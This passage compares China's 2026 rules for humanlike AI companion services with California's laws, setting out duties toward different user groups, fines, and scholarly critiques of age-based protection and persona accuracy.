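China's Interim Measures for humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that customer service, work assistants and factual question-answering fall outside the rules unless they involve such interaction. A chatbot's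 persona may therefore help determine whether the rules apply to it.

| Group | Main duties in China |
|---|---|
| All users | Tell them they are talking to AI; do not cater to them excessively, induce emotional dependence or manipulate them into harmful decisions; let them leave easily |
| Users who show signs of excessive dependence | Display reminders that the content comes from AI, and reminders of time spent after every two consecutive hours |
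| Users in a life-threatening situation | Intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | No virtual partners or family members; a special mode with time limits and parental controls; a guardian's consent for other humanlike services if the child is under 14 |
| Elderly users | Guidance on healthy use and prominent safety warnings |

Unlike California's laws, China's ban on inducing dependence protects adults as well as children. The Chinese rules also require companies to respond to signs of dependence, so they have to make some of the inferences a trait-based rule would need. But the required response is a reminder, not a different persona, so a wrong guess does the user little harm. Most fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

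辛, a researcher at Fudan University, contrasts the two approaches in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which discusses a draft of the Chinese rules. In this account, American laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and protects them more broadly. SB 1119 does little to change that contrast because it is about children. Just Security argues that American regulation should address the risks of AI companions for people of all ages, ideally at the federal level.

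The Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes the Measures for using only age to decide who is vulnerable, since the two groups that get special protection are minors and elderly people. 董 and 汪 propose also considering users' mental state. This could protect a depressed 35-year-old whom the age categories miss, but a company would have to ask about that person's mental health or infer it, which brings errors and privacy risks.

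Neither California's laws nor the main duties in China's rules require a company to show that its chatbot is equally accurate in every tone. A company can therefore offer a warm persona and meet its duties on disclosure and dependence without telling users whether that persona makes more mistakes.
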